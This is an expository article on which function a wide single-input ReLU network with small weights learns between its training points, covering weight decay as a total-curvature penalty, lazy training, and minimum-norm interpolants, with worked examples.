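# Which function a wide ReLU network with small weights learns between its training points

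## Why fitting the data does not determine the function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. In regression, each example is a pair (x, y), and the network's output at x should be close to y. Networks today usually have far more parameters than there are examples, so many parameter settings fit the examples exactly, and the resulting functions can differ at any input between the examples. Something other than the data must therefore determine which function training produces. Researchers call this the method's inductive bias.

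The inductive bias of the large networks used in practice is hard to put into a formula. It is much easier to do this for a network that has one hidden layer and takes a single number as input. In the best-understood cases, such a network ends training close to the function that bends least, by some measure, among all those that pass through the data. Most of the theory is about which measure applies.

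### A network with one input is a bent line

The network in question computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙx + bₙ) + c.

The function max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each of the n terms is a hidden unit with a hidden weight w, a hidden bias b and an output weight a. The width of the network is n, and the constant c only moves the whole graph up or down.

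A single hidden unit has a kink at x = −b/w, where wx + b = 0. It is flat on one side of the kink and has slope aw on the other, which is the right side if w is positive and the left side if w is negative. In both cases, the slope changes by a|w| from left to right across the kink. Every network of this kind is a sum of n such units, so it is a continuous piecewise-linear function with at most n kinks.

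*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) rewrites the network in these terms, with a kink position, a slope change and an orientation for each unit. Multiplying a unit's w and b by any positive number t and dividing its a by t leaves the function unchanged. One function therefore has uncountably many parameter settings, some of them arbitrarily large, which is why Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, argue for measuring the complexity of the function rather than of any one setting. These settings all give the same predictions, but other settings can agree on the data and differ elsewhere, which is a problem for prediction.

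### Infinitely many exact fits

Five points will serve as the example dataset: (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The simplest interpolant, meaning a function that passes exactly through every training point, joins neighbouring points by straight segments and continues the first and last segments outwards. This is the linear spline. Its successive slopes are −1, 0, 1 and 0, and three hidden units are enough to build it:

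max(0, −x − 1) + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The kinks are at −1, 0 and 1. At x = −2, only the first unit is active, and it outputs 1. At x = 2, the other two units contribute 2 − 1 = 1.

Now add three more units,

4000·max(0, x − 0.25) − 8000·max(0, x − 0.5) + 4000·max(0, x − 0.75).

Their sum is zero to the left of 0.25 and to the right of 0.75, and it rises to 1000 at x = 0.5. The six-unit network still passes through all five points, but its value at x = 0.5 is 1000.5, while the linear spline's is 0.5. A spike of any other height would fit the data equally well.

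If the hidden weights and biases are fixed so that all the kinks are in different places, fitting N data points means solving N linear equations for the n output weights. If n is larger than N and the equations have a solution, the solutions form a space of at least n − N dimensions, and each one gives a different function. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, concludes that for a network with many more hidden neurons than data points, little can be said about the function between two neighbouring points without knowing how the parameters were obtained.

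Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019) point out in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* that once there are at least as many hidden units as data points, some networks with zero training error exceed 9999 in absolute value on more than 99% of the interval from −1 to 1. With one input, such a network can be built from very steep lines, one through each data point, that alternately rise and fall and meet at a single kink in each gap between points.

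### Penalties, written down or not

The standard way to rule out such fits is to charge for large parameters. In this setting the parameter norm is half the sum of the squared hidden and output weights,

½(a₁² + w₁² + … + aₙ² + wₙ²),

and weight decay means training with a multiple λ of this norm added to the loss, the measure of misfit on the data. (The name comes from the effect on a training step, which now also shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion.) The three-unit network above has parameter norm 3. With the spike the norm is about 48 million as written. Rescaling the three new units so that each has hidden and output weights of equal size brings it down to 16,003, still a steep price.

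Rescaling changes the norm but not the function, so we define a function's representation cost as the smallest norm at which networks of any width can represent it or approximate it arbitrarily closely. An interpolant with the lowest representation cost is called a minimum-norm interpolant, and weight decay leads to one when λ is tiny. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves the corresponding result about parameters for networks of a fixed width and suitable losses. As λ goes to zero, the minimisers of the penalised loss can accumulate only at parameter settings with the smallest norm among those that minimise the unpenalised loss.

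The norm above leaves out the hidden biases, whereas the norm in the 2026 theorem includes them. Including them raises the norm of the three-unit network from 3 to 4, and it changes which functions have the smallest norm. Parhi and Nowak (2023) note in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* that practice varies too.

The other convention is the free affine term, a straight line px + q added to the network with no penalty on p or q. Engineers call it a skip connection because it carries the input past the hidden layer. It adds no new functions, since two hidden units already make a straight line: x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its only effect is to remove the penalty on that line. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, adopt it, like several others, mainly because it simplifies the formulas.

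Weight decay is an explicit penalty written into the objective, so the best function under that objective is the same whatever algorithm is used to find it. But training can favour some fits over others even without a penalty. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its output u + v should equal 2. Every pair on the line u + v = 2 is an exact fit. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here the loss depends only on the sum, so u and v always move by equal amounts. From (0, 0) they end at (1, 1), and from (1, 0) they end at (1.5, 0.5). Each is the exact fit nearest to the starting point, although the objective includes no term for distance. This preference is called an implicit bias, and unlike an explicit penalty it depends on where training starts. The same thing happens in any least-squares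 problem whose model is linear in its parameters. Jin and Montúfar (2020) build their analysis of wide networks on this fact in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*.

Both effects show up in an experiment in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023). Networks with 200 hidden units fitted values of |x| at 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and at their mirror images between −2 and −1, with no data in between. Small initial weights tended to give the sharp V of |x| in the gap. Larger initial weights and stronger weight decay gave something closer to the flat-bottomed max(|x|, 1). The optimiser, meaning the variant of gradient descent, had far less influence than initial weight size or weight decay.

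### Measuring how much a function bends

For a smooth function, the second derivative f'' is the rate at which the slope changes. For a piecewise-linear function, it is zero between kinks and undefined at them. To capture the changes in slope at the kinks, we treat f'' as mass spread along the x-axis, where the mass in an interval is the slope at its right end minus the slope at its left end. For a smooth function, this is the ordinary integral of f''. For a piecewise-linear function, the slope changes only at the kinks, so all the mass sits there, in point masses (Dirac deltas) equal to the jumps in slope. A hidden unit contributes a point mass a|w| at x = −b/w.

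Total curvature is the integral of |f''|, where each kink adds the absolute value of its change in slope. When all the kinks are in different places, it equals the sum of |a||w| over the hidden units, as Parhi and Nowak derive. Units that share a kink can partly cancel, and then the sum is only an upper bound. Total curvature is also the total variation of the slope, which is the total distance the slope moves, up and down, as x runs from left to right. For the linear spline of the example dataset, the slope goes from −1 to 0, up to 1 and back to 0, a distance of 3.

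The older measure in numerical analysis is the integral of (f'')², which differs from total curvature in how it measures sharp corners. Suppose the slope changes steadily by an amount s over a stretch of length h. The total curvature is |s| whatever h is, but the squared measure is s²/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks and is infinite for a true kink. Total curvature is therefore the same whether the slope changes suddenly or gradually, as long as it changes by the same amount in the same direction. For example, |x| and max(|x|, 1) both have total curvature 2.

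### Two splines through the same five points

The interpolant with the smallest integral of (f'')² is the natural cubic spline. Nothing in the minimisation problem mentions cubics, but the solution turns out to be a cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring data points, with slope and second derivative continuous throughout, and a straight line outside the data. This is Holladay's theorem. For the example dataset, let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the spline's second derivatives at −1, 0 and 1; at the two end points they are zero. Making the slopes of adjoining cubics agree gives three equations, whose right-hand sides are six times the slope changes of the linear spline:

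4M₁ + M₂ = 6

M₁ + 4M₂ + M₃ = 6

M₂ + 4M₃ = −6

The solution is M₁ = 15/14, M₂ = 12/7 and M₃ = −27/14. Halfway between two neighbouring points, the spline's height is the average of their y-values minus one sixteenth of the sum of their second derivatives. The height is about −0.174 at x = −0.5, which is below the two neighbouring data points, both at height 0, and about 0.513 at x = 0.5. *Cubic spline interpolation* (Lewanowicz, 2013) gives a formula for the squared measure, which multiplies each slope change of the linear spline by the cubic spline's second derivative at the same point and adds the products. Here the sum is 33/7, or about 4.71.

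| | Linear spline | Natural cubic spline | Linear spline with spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at x = −0.5 | 0 | −0.174 | 0 |
| Value at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 1000.5 |
| Value at x = 3 | 1 | 0.679 | 1 |
| Total curvature | 3 | 3.81 | 16,003 |
| Integral of (f'')² | infinite | 4.71 | infinite |

The natural cubic spline scores better than the spike on both measures, but only total curvature distinguishes the spike from the linear spline. The measures rank the two splines differently, and the splines' predictions differ most outside the data.

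### Which measure training minimises

There are two main answers, each for a different way of training. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) proved the first in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* Weight decay on all the hidden and output weights, but not on the hidden biases, amounts to a penalty on total curvature, the integral of |f''|. Without a free affine term, the penalty is instead the larger of the total curvature and |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two far ends. According to *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023), the second quantity is larger only with very few points or an extreme slope. For the linear spline of the example dataset, it is 1 and the total curvature is 3. A linear spline is always among the minimum-norm interpolants, but often it is not the only one.

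This answer describes the minimum of the penalised objective, but gradient descent may not reach that minimum. Hanin thought it plausible "but by no means obvious" that it would, even when the weight decay fades to zero during training.

The second answer needs no weight decay. In a very wide network, each parameter can stay almost at its initial value while the many small changes add up to an exact fit; this is lazy training. Jin and Montúfar showed that gradient descent then selects, up to a straight-line adjustment of the data and an error that shrinks like 1/√n, the interpolant that minimises the integral of

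(f''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x)

over the range of the data. Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and the curvature weight ζ(x) depends only on the probability distribution of the initial hidden weights and biases. Where ζ is large, bending is cheap. If ζ is constant across the data and the network starts at zero, the result is the natural cubic spline. Heiss and colleagues reached a closely related spline for networks whose random hidden weights and biases never change at all, so that training adjusts only the output weights.

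The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the hidden weights and biases change substantially and the kinks move with them. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found that the same architecture can train either way, depending largely on the relative size of the initial weights in the two layers. The network learned cubic splines when the hidden layer barely changed and the initialisation was uniform. When the hidden layer did change, the kinks gathered at data points and the fit was closer to a linear spline, even though the loss did not penalise the weights.

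## How a bound on the weights becomes a penalty on curvature

Weight decay sums the squared weights, but the penalty Savarese and colleagues derived from it, the integral of |f''|, contains no square. The squares disappear because each hidden unit has two weights, and one can shrink while the other grows to compensate. The rest of the derivation accounts for where the kinks are and which way the units face. As before, the parameter norm excludes the hidden biases.

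Interest in the size of weights, rather than their number, comes partly from an experiment that Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro reported in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on two collections of small images, with no explicit penalty. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error, but the error on new images kept falling as they added more. Even with 5% of the labels replaced by random ones, wider networks did not overfit significantly. They concluded that something other than the number of units was limiting the complexity of the learned function, and suggested that it might be a norm of the weights.

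### Squares on two layers act like absolute values on one

Rescaling a hidden unit a·max(0, wx + b) by a positive factor t, to weights tw and a/t, changes its share of the parameter norm to ½(t²w² + a²/t²) but not its output. The arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so

½(t²w² + a²/t²) ≥ |a||w|.

The two sides are equal when t² = |a|/|w|, which makes the two weights equal in size. For example, a unit with w = 2 and a = 8 contributes 34 to the norm. With t = 2, both weights become 4 and the contribution drops to 2 × 8 = 16, the smallest value any rescaling can give.

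The product |a||w| does not depend on t. We can therefore give every hidden weight size 1 and move the whole product into the output weight. Minimising half the sum of squares over both layers is then the same problem as minimising

|a₁| + … + |aₙ|, with every hidden weight equal to 1 or −1.

Neyshabur and colleagues proved this for any number of inputs, and Savarese and colleagues checked that the proof still holds when the hidden biases are free. *PathProx* (2022) calls the equal-size condition neural balance and builds a training algorithm on the sum of products.

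The penalty has to cover both layers. If it covered only the output weights, a large enough t would bring it arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function. Savarese and colleagues contrast this with Andrew Barron's theory from the early 1990s, which dealt with sigmoidal units, smooth steps between two fixed levels. The output of such a unit stays between those levels however large its hidden weights are, so a bound on the output weights alone still constrains the function.

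### Smooth functions need infinitely many units but not a large norm

A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it cannot equal a smooth function unless that function is a straight line. The definition of representation cost allows approximation because the cost would otherwise be infinite for every other smooth function.

The function that is 0 for negative x, x²/2 between 0 and 1, and x − ½ beyond 1 has a slope that rises steadily from 0 to 1. We can approximate it with m hidden units that all have hidden weight 1 and output weight 1/m, with kinks at 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, 1 − 1/(2m). The network's slope then climbs in m equal steps, and the largest error is 1/(8m²), or 0.00125 with ten units. The number of units needed for a given accuracy, which classical approximation theory studies, grows without limit as the error shrinks. But the output weights add up to 1 for every m, so the representation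 cost is at most 1.

Savarese and colleagues' definition of approximation needed a correction. It required a network to stay within ε of the function along the whole line. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) requires this only where |x| ≤ 1/ε, along with exact agreement at x = 0. The change matters for the function that is 0 for negative x and x − ln(1 + x) for positive x. Its slope rises from 0 to 1, but it never becomes a straight line, whereas a finite network is straight beyond its last kink. The gap between the function and any finite network therefore grows without limit. Under the original definition, the required bound on the weights is infinite, although the theorem's formula gives 1. The corrected definition also gives 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) likewise requires uniform approximation only on bounded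 regions.

In the limit of infinite width, we can describe a network by how its output weight is spread along the x-axis. A unit with hidden weight 1 and its kink at k computes max(0, x − k) and faces right. With hidden weight −1 it computes max(0, k − x) and faces left. Let R(k) be the density of output weight on right-facing units with a kink at k, and L(k) the density on left-facing ones. Both can be negative, and both can include point masses. The network is

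f(x) = ∫ R(k)·max(0, x − k) dk + ∫ L(k)·max(0, k − x) dk + c,

and the sum of absolute output weights becomes the total mass

∫ (|R(k)| + |L(k)|) dk.

Mathematicians call such a spread of positive and negative mass a signed measure. For a finite network, the measure consists entirely of point masses. (If a lot of the mass lies far out, the integrals for f can diverge. Ongie and colleagues prevent this by subtracting from each unit its value at x = 0, which changes only the constant c.) The representation cost of f is the smallest total mass for any R, L and c that produce f. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) calls this smallest total mass the variation seminorm of f, and calls the corresponding sum for a finite network the network's path norm.

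### Convex neural networks

Training in terms of R and L is a convex problem for the usual losses, because f depends linearly on R, L and c, and the loss and the total mass are both convex. This means that the objective at the average of two candidates is never higher than the average of their objective values, so every local minimum is a global one.

The original parameters lack this property. Swapping the two units of the network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) in the parameter list doesn't change the function it computes, so if one ordering fits the data perfectly, the other does too. But averaging the two lists makes both output weights zero, and the network then outputs zero everywhere.

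The idea is older than the work on ReLU networks. In *Convex Neural Networks*, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2005) treated a network as containing every possible hidden unit, so that training only has to choose the output weights. They penalised the absolute values of these weights, which tends to set most of them exactly to zero and leave a finite network. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, they proved that the optimum needs at most one more unit than there are examples. Their algorithm adds one unit at a time, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible with the remaining errors, and reaches the global optimum when no further unit can lower the objective. Although the training problem is convex, finding the next unit is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows when the units are step functions.

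Neyshabur and colleagues showed that once a ReLU network has more hidden units than there are training examples, training it with weight decay on both layers is equivalent to training the convex network with all possible units. The best function is the same whether a network learns its hidden units or selects them from a complete list.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares this penalty with the sum of squared output weights when the hidden units are fixed. If we replace a unit with output weight 1 by m units with output weight 1/m and almost the same kink, the absolute values still add up to 1, but the squares add up to only 1/m. The squared penalty is therefore smaller when a bend is spread over many units. In the continuous limit, a single ReLU generally has an infinite norm under the squared penalty but a finite one under the absolute-value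 penalty. The integral of (f'')² and total curvature differ in the same way.

### The second derivative fixes everything except a straight line

It remains to find the smallest total mass for a given f. At a point x, the active units are the right-facing ones with kinks to the left of x and the left-facing ones with kinks to the right. The slope is therefore

f'(x) = [∫ R(k) dk over k < x] − [∫ L(k) dk over k > x].

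Crossing a kink from left to right changes the slope by the unit's output weight, whichever way the unit faces, so

f''(x) = R(x) + L(x).

The function thus determines the total output weight at every kink position, and the only freedom left is how to split it between the two directions. Moving an amount d of output weight from the right-facing to the left-facing unit at k adds

d·max(0, k − x) − d·max(0, x − k) = d(k − x),

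which is a straight line. The split affects no other part of the function.

Savarese and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of differential equations. The second derivative of a ReLU is a point mass, so the ReLU is a Green's function of the second derivative, which means that ReLUs can be combined to solve f'' = u for a given u. Fitting a wide network amounts to doing this in reverse, since the fitted weights determine f''.

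The straight line still has to come out right. The constant c takes care of its height at no cost. For its slope, let x go to the two ends of the axis in the formula for f'. On the far right all the right-facing units are active, so f'(+∞) = ∫ R(k) dk, and on the far left f'(−∞) = −∫ L(k) dk. Adding the two gives

∫ (R(k) − L(k)) dk = f'(−∞) + f'(+∞).

This is the only constraint on the split. Write S for its right-hand side, the end-slope sum, and T for the total curvature ∫|f''|.

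### The cheapest split

For any two numbers, |R| + |L| is the larger of |R + L| and |R − L|. Writing D for R − L, we can therefore express the total mass as

∫ max(|f''(k)|, |D(k)|) dk,

where D can be anything that integrates to S. This is at least T, because the integrand is never smaller than |f''|. It is also at least ∫|D|, which cannot be less than |S|. No split can cost less than the larger of T and |S|.

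Some split always costs exactly that much. If |S| ≤ T and T is not zero, take D(k) = (S/T)·|f''(k)|. It integrates to S and is nowhere larger in size than |f''|, so the cost is T. If |S| > T, give D the size |f''| everywhere and the sign of S, and put the missing |S| − T at any one position as a point mass. The cost is then |S|. The extra mass consists of two units that share a kink, face opposite ways and have output weights of opposite sign, which together make a straight line. If T and S are both zero, the function is constant and costs nothing. In every case the representation cost is

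max(∫|f''|, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)|).

Savarese and colleagues solve the same minimisation with a Lagrange multiplier, which is zero when total curvature determines the minimum and nonzero when the end slopes do. Later work on one-input networks builds on the formula. For example, *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) extends the study of minimum-norm networks to classifiers.

The end-slope sum can raise the cost above the total curvature only if the function rises everywhere or falls everywhere. Savarese and colleagues also show that the cost never exceeds the total curvature plus twice the smallest absolute slope of the function. If the function is level anywhere, the cost is therefore just the total curvature. The same holds if it rises in one place and falls in another, since its slope then has to pass through zero or jump across it.

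### What some simple functions cost

A single hidden unit has total curvature |a||w|. It is flat on one side and has a slope of magnitude |a||w| on the other, so the absolute value of the sum of its end slopes is also |a||w|. Its weight penalty is therefore |a||w|, and no other combination of units can produce the same function with a lower penalty.

A straight line of slope s has no curvature, but both of its end slopes are s, so its penalty is 2|s|. The network s·max(0, x) − s·max(0, −x) achieves this when all four of its weights have size √|s|, because half the sum of their squares is then 2|s|.

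The tilted V |x| + px shows how the two quantities take over from each other. We can write it as

(1 + p)·max(0, x) + (1 − p)·max(0, −x),

which costs |1 + p| + |1 − p|. As long as p is between −1 and 1 this equals 2, the same as for the upright V. Tilting moves output weight from one unit to the other and adds none. At p = 1 the left arm is level and its unit has vanished. Any further tilt needs a negative output weight on the left, and the cost becomes 2|p|.

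The linear spline of the example dataset has total curvature 3 and an end-slope sum of −1, so it costs 3. The three-unit network from the previous section achieves this with one left-facing and two right-facing units, but so do many other networks. For instance, we can set D to −⅓ at each kink, which gives six units:

| Kink | Output weight facing right | Output weight facing left |
|---|---|---|
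| −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | −2/3 | −1/3 |

The absolute values again add up to 3, and the function is the same at every x. Two minimum-norm networks can therefore compute the same function with different parameters, even when they are not rescalings of each other.

Adding the line 3x to the spline changes its slopes from −1, 0, 1, 0 to 2, 3, 4, 3. The total curvature is still 3, but the sum of the two end slopes is now 5, so the cost is also 5.

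| Function | Total curvature | Absolute end-slope sum | Cost | Cost with a free affine term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line of slope 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| V with slopes −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same V plus 2x | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Linear spline of the example dataset | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The same spline plus 3x | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

### Why the biases, and sometimes a straight line, must be free

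The last column follows from the constraint on the split. If the network includes an unpenalised line px + q, p can supply any slope the hidden units don't, so R − L no longer has to integrate to S. Any split with |D| ≤ |f''| is then optimal, and the penalty is the total curvature. Ongie and colleagues use the even split, R = L = ½f'', in which the units pair up into absolute values |x − k|. Each function has exactly one such network. They added the unpenalised line because the correction for the end slopes has no comparably simple formula when there are several inputs.

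Because the hidden biases are not penalised, a kink counts the same in the total mass wherever it is, even though a kink at position k requires a bias of size |k||w|. Rescaling a unit multiplies its bias along with its hidden weight, so if the biases entered the norm, the smallest penalty for a unit would be |a|·√(w² + b²), or |a||w|·√(1 + k²), and bending would be penalised more further from the origin. Bach's version of the problem is of this type, because he normalises each unit's hidden weight and bias together, after scaling the bias by the radius of the data. If the network had no hidden biases at all, every kink would be at x = 0.

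Because the hidden biases are free, it also makes no difference whether the network has an output constant c. A unit with hidden weight zero, a very large bias and a tiny output weight can produce any constant while adding almost nothing to the norm of the weights.

### How many hidden units are enough

The theorem allows any number of hidden units. A real network has a fixed width, but about N units are enough to achieve the same minimum of the penalised objective on N data points.

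A network's outputs at the N data points can be treated as one point in N-dimensional space. Apart from the constant c, a function of cost B is a weighted average of single units with output weight B or −B, so its point is the same weighted average of their points. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in N dimensions is also a weighted average of at most N + 1 of them. Some network with at most N + 1 units therefore gives the same outputs on the data at no greater cost. In *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* (2007), Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues gave the rigorous version for infinitely many possible units.

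A further argument, which Savarese and colleagues take from work on sparse regression, removes one more unit. If the kinks are fixed and more than N units have nonzero output weights, we can change these weights in some direction, or in the opposite one, without changing any of the N outputs, because the outputs depend linearly on the weights. Until a weight reaches zero, the sum of absolute values changes at a constant rate, so it does not increase in at least one of the two directions. Some weight must shrink as we move in that direction. When the first one reaches zero, its unit drops out, and we can repeat the procedure until at most N units are left. Five units are therefore enough for the five points of the example dataset, and the linear spline uses only three.

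The smaller network matches the original at the data points but can differ from it in between. A network of width N can reach the lowest value of the objective, and every global minimum at that width is also a global minimum for unlimited width. The converse is false because some functions that attain the minimum are smooth, and no finite network can represent them exactly.

Savarese and colleagues give an example in which gradient-based training found a global minimum, though it need not do so in general. They fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using the squared loss and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached 4.35, the lowest possible penalty for an exact fit, but they learned different functions, since gradual and sharp bends can have the same penalty.

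## The shapes of minimum-norm fits between and beyond the data points

Even when the penalty does not single out one fit, all minimum-norm interpolants follow the same straight segment in some gaps between neighbouring data points. In the other gaps, they can follow many different curves inside a triangle. The way the linear spline bends at the data points determines whether the fit in a gap is fixed or can vary.

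The penalty again excludes hidden biases. We first consider networks that also have an unpenalized affine term, so the penalty on a function is its total curvature. Removing this term mainly affects predictions outside the range of the data.

### No interpolant bends less than the linear spline

Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the slopes of the linear spline's segments from left to right. Any interpolant has to rise by the same amount across a gap as the spline does, so it has the same average slope there. Either its slope is constant at that value, or it is larger in one part of the gap and smaller in another. In the second case, the slope passes through the average somewhere in the gap or jumps across it at a kink. As x runs from left to right, the slope therefore has to get from s₁ to s₂, then to s₃, and so on. The total distance it moves is at least

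|s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂| + …,

with one term for each data point except the first and the last. The slope of the linear spline moves exactly this far, so the spline is a minimum-norm interpolant.

Savarese and colleagues use much the same argument, after smoothing the function so that its slope takes the average value exactly. The result was known before it was applied to networks. In *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (2020), Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues credit it to work on splines by Koenker and colleagues and by Mammen and van de Geer.

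### Two bends in the same direction can merge

In the example dataset, the linear spline bends upwards by 1 at x = −1 and by 1 again at x = 0. We can replace these two bends with a single one, twice as large, halfway between them:

max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x) becomes 2·max(0, x + 0.5).

Both expressions are 0 to the left of −1 and 2x + 1 to the right of 0, so the fit changes only between −1 and 0, where it now dips to −0.5 instead of staying level. It still passes through all five points, and its total curvature is still 3. The slope can also rise steadily from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0. The fit in this gap is then the parabola x(x + 1), which dips to −0.25, and the total curvature is again 3.

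There is a limit to this freedom. Suppose we add a sixth point (−0.5, v) and join all six points by straight segments:

| v | Slope changes at −1, −0.5, 0 and 1 | Total curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2, −0.4, 1.2, −1 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 1, −1 | 3 |
| −0.25 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, −1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0, 2, 0, −1 | 3 |
| −0.6 | −0.2, 2.4, −0.2, −1 | 3.8 |

As long as the first three changes in slope are all upward or zero, they always add up to 2. If v is above 0 or below −0.5, the slope has to both rise and fall, so the total size of the changes is greater than 2.

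Between 0 and 1, however, the minimum-norm fit must be straight, because the spline bends upwards at 0 and downwards at 1. Moving the fit a small distance d above or below this straight segment at x = 0.5 adds 4d to the total curvature.

### Hanin's complete description

Hanin showed that these two cases cover everything that can happen. The following procedure produces all the minimum-norm interpolants of a dataset with at least four points:

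1. At every data point except the first and the last, note whether the slope of the linear spline rises (+), falls (−) or stays the same (0).
2. To the left of the second point and to the right of the second-to-last, draw the linear spline, with its first and last segments extended outwards.
3. In each remaining gap, draw the linear spline if the signs at the two ends differ or if either is 0.
4. If both signs are +, draw any convex curve, meaning one whose slope never decreases, that stays on or below the spline's segment and on or above the extensions of the two neighbouring segments. If both signs are −, turn this upside down: the curve must be concave and lie on or above the segment and on or below the extensions.

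Where several gaps of the last kind adjoin, the curve must also remain convex, or concave, across the data points that they share. The example dataset has signs +, + and −, which gives:

| Range of x | Signs at its ends | Minimum-norm fits |
|---|---|---|
| Left of −1 | none, + | −x − 1 |
| −1 to 0 | +, + | Any convex curve between max(−x − 1, x) and 0 |
| 0 to 1 | +, − | x |
| Right of 1 | −, none | 1 |

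A minimum-norm interpolant must equal 0.5 at x = 0.5, but it can take any value from −0.5 to 0 at x = −0.5. The natural cubic spline's value of −0.174 at x = −0.5 is within this range, but the spline is not a minimum-norm interpolant because it bends between 0 and 1.

A second dataset shows why convexity has to hold across shared points. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 6) give slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3, so all three signs are + and both middle gaps are open. In the gap from 1 to 2, the neighbouring segments meet at (1.5, 0), the lowest corner of the permitted triangle. In the gap from 2 to 3, the corner is (2.5, 1.5). A fit through the first corner reaches (2, 1) with slope 2. Its slope cannot decrease after that and must average 2 over the next gap, so the fit must be straight there. A fit through both corners would be convex within each gap, but its slopes would be 0, 2, 1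 and 3, giving a total curvature of 5 instead of 3.

Hanin's proof repeatedly compares a supposed minimum-norm fit with a straightened version. If the slope rose and then fell between two neighboring data points, straightening the fit there would lower the total curvature, so the slope cannot both rise and fall within a gap. The first segment is already fixed, and Hanin works rightward from it, one data point at a time. At a point with sign +, the fit's slope just before the point is no larger than its slope just after, and both lie between the slopes of the two adjoining spline segments. Therefore, no minimum-norm fit is steeper anywhere than the spline's steepest segment. Hanin uses this result to bound the prediction error.

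The theorem covers functions with finitely many straight pieces, which is the kind every finite ReLU network computes. Debarre and colleagues proved the corresponding result for all functions with finite total curvature, including smooth ones like the parabola above. Hanin notes that Blanc and colleagues reached the same conclusions about a different training procedure, which adds random noise to the labels and uses no weight decay.

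### How often the fit is unique

According to Debarre and colleagues, the linear spline is the only minimum-norm interpolant exactly when no two neighbouring inner data points bend it in the same direction. With three data points there is only one inner point, so the fit is always unique. With ten points there are eight inner ones, and if the spline bends at all of them, only two of the 256 possible patterns of bend directions alternate all the way. The patterns are not equally likely, and ordinary data favour those that don't alternate. If we sample a smooth curve closely enough, neighbouring points nearly always bend the spline in the same direction, so minimizing the norm doesn't determine the fit in most gaps.

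If two different fits both have the minimum norm, so does every weighted average of them, so there is either one minimum-norm fit or uncountably many. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) points out that minimum-norm interpolants need not be unique, but that a mild uniform convexity of the norm guarantees uniqueness. The integral of (f'')² has the necessary property. Its value for the average of two different interpolants is strictly less than the average of its values for the two, so only one interpolant, the natural cubic spline, minimizes it. Total curvature lacks this property, because when two functions bend in the same direction, the total curvature of their average equals the average of their total curvatures.

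### Five multipliers that prove the result

Debarre and colleagues use a single calculation to prove that the linear spline is optimal and to find the open gaps. They construct a function η that is 0 at and beyond the outermost data points, equals 1, −1 or 0 at each inner point according to that point's sign, and is linear between neighboring points. For the example dataset, η is 0, 1, 1, −1 and 0 at the five points.

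Integrating by parts twice turns ∫ηf'' into ∫η''f. Since η is piecewise linear, η'' consists of point masses at the data points, equal to its changes in slope. Here these are 1, −1, −2, 3 and −1, so

∫ηf'' = f(−2) − f(−1) − 2f(0) + 3f(1) − f(2).

The right-hand side depends on f only at the data points, where all interpolants have the same values, so it equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 3 − 1 = 3 for every interpolant. Because η stays between −1 and 1, the left-hand side is at most the total curvature. Every interpolant therefore has a total curvature of at least 3.

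To reach 3, an interpolant must bend upward only where η = 1, which is anywhere between −1 and 0, and downward only where η = −1, which is at x = 1. The interpolants that do this are the fits in the table above.

Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, obtain such multipliers from the dual of the training problem, a second optimisation problem whose maximum equals the training problem's minimum. The dual maximises the sum of vᵢyᵢ, where vᵢ is the multiplier for data point i. The multipliers must satisfy a constraint for every possible hidden unit with hidden weight 1 or −1 and any bias. If we multiply the unit's output at each data point by vᵢ and add up the results, the sum must stay between −1 and 1. An optimal network uses only units whose sum is exactly 1 or −1.

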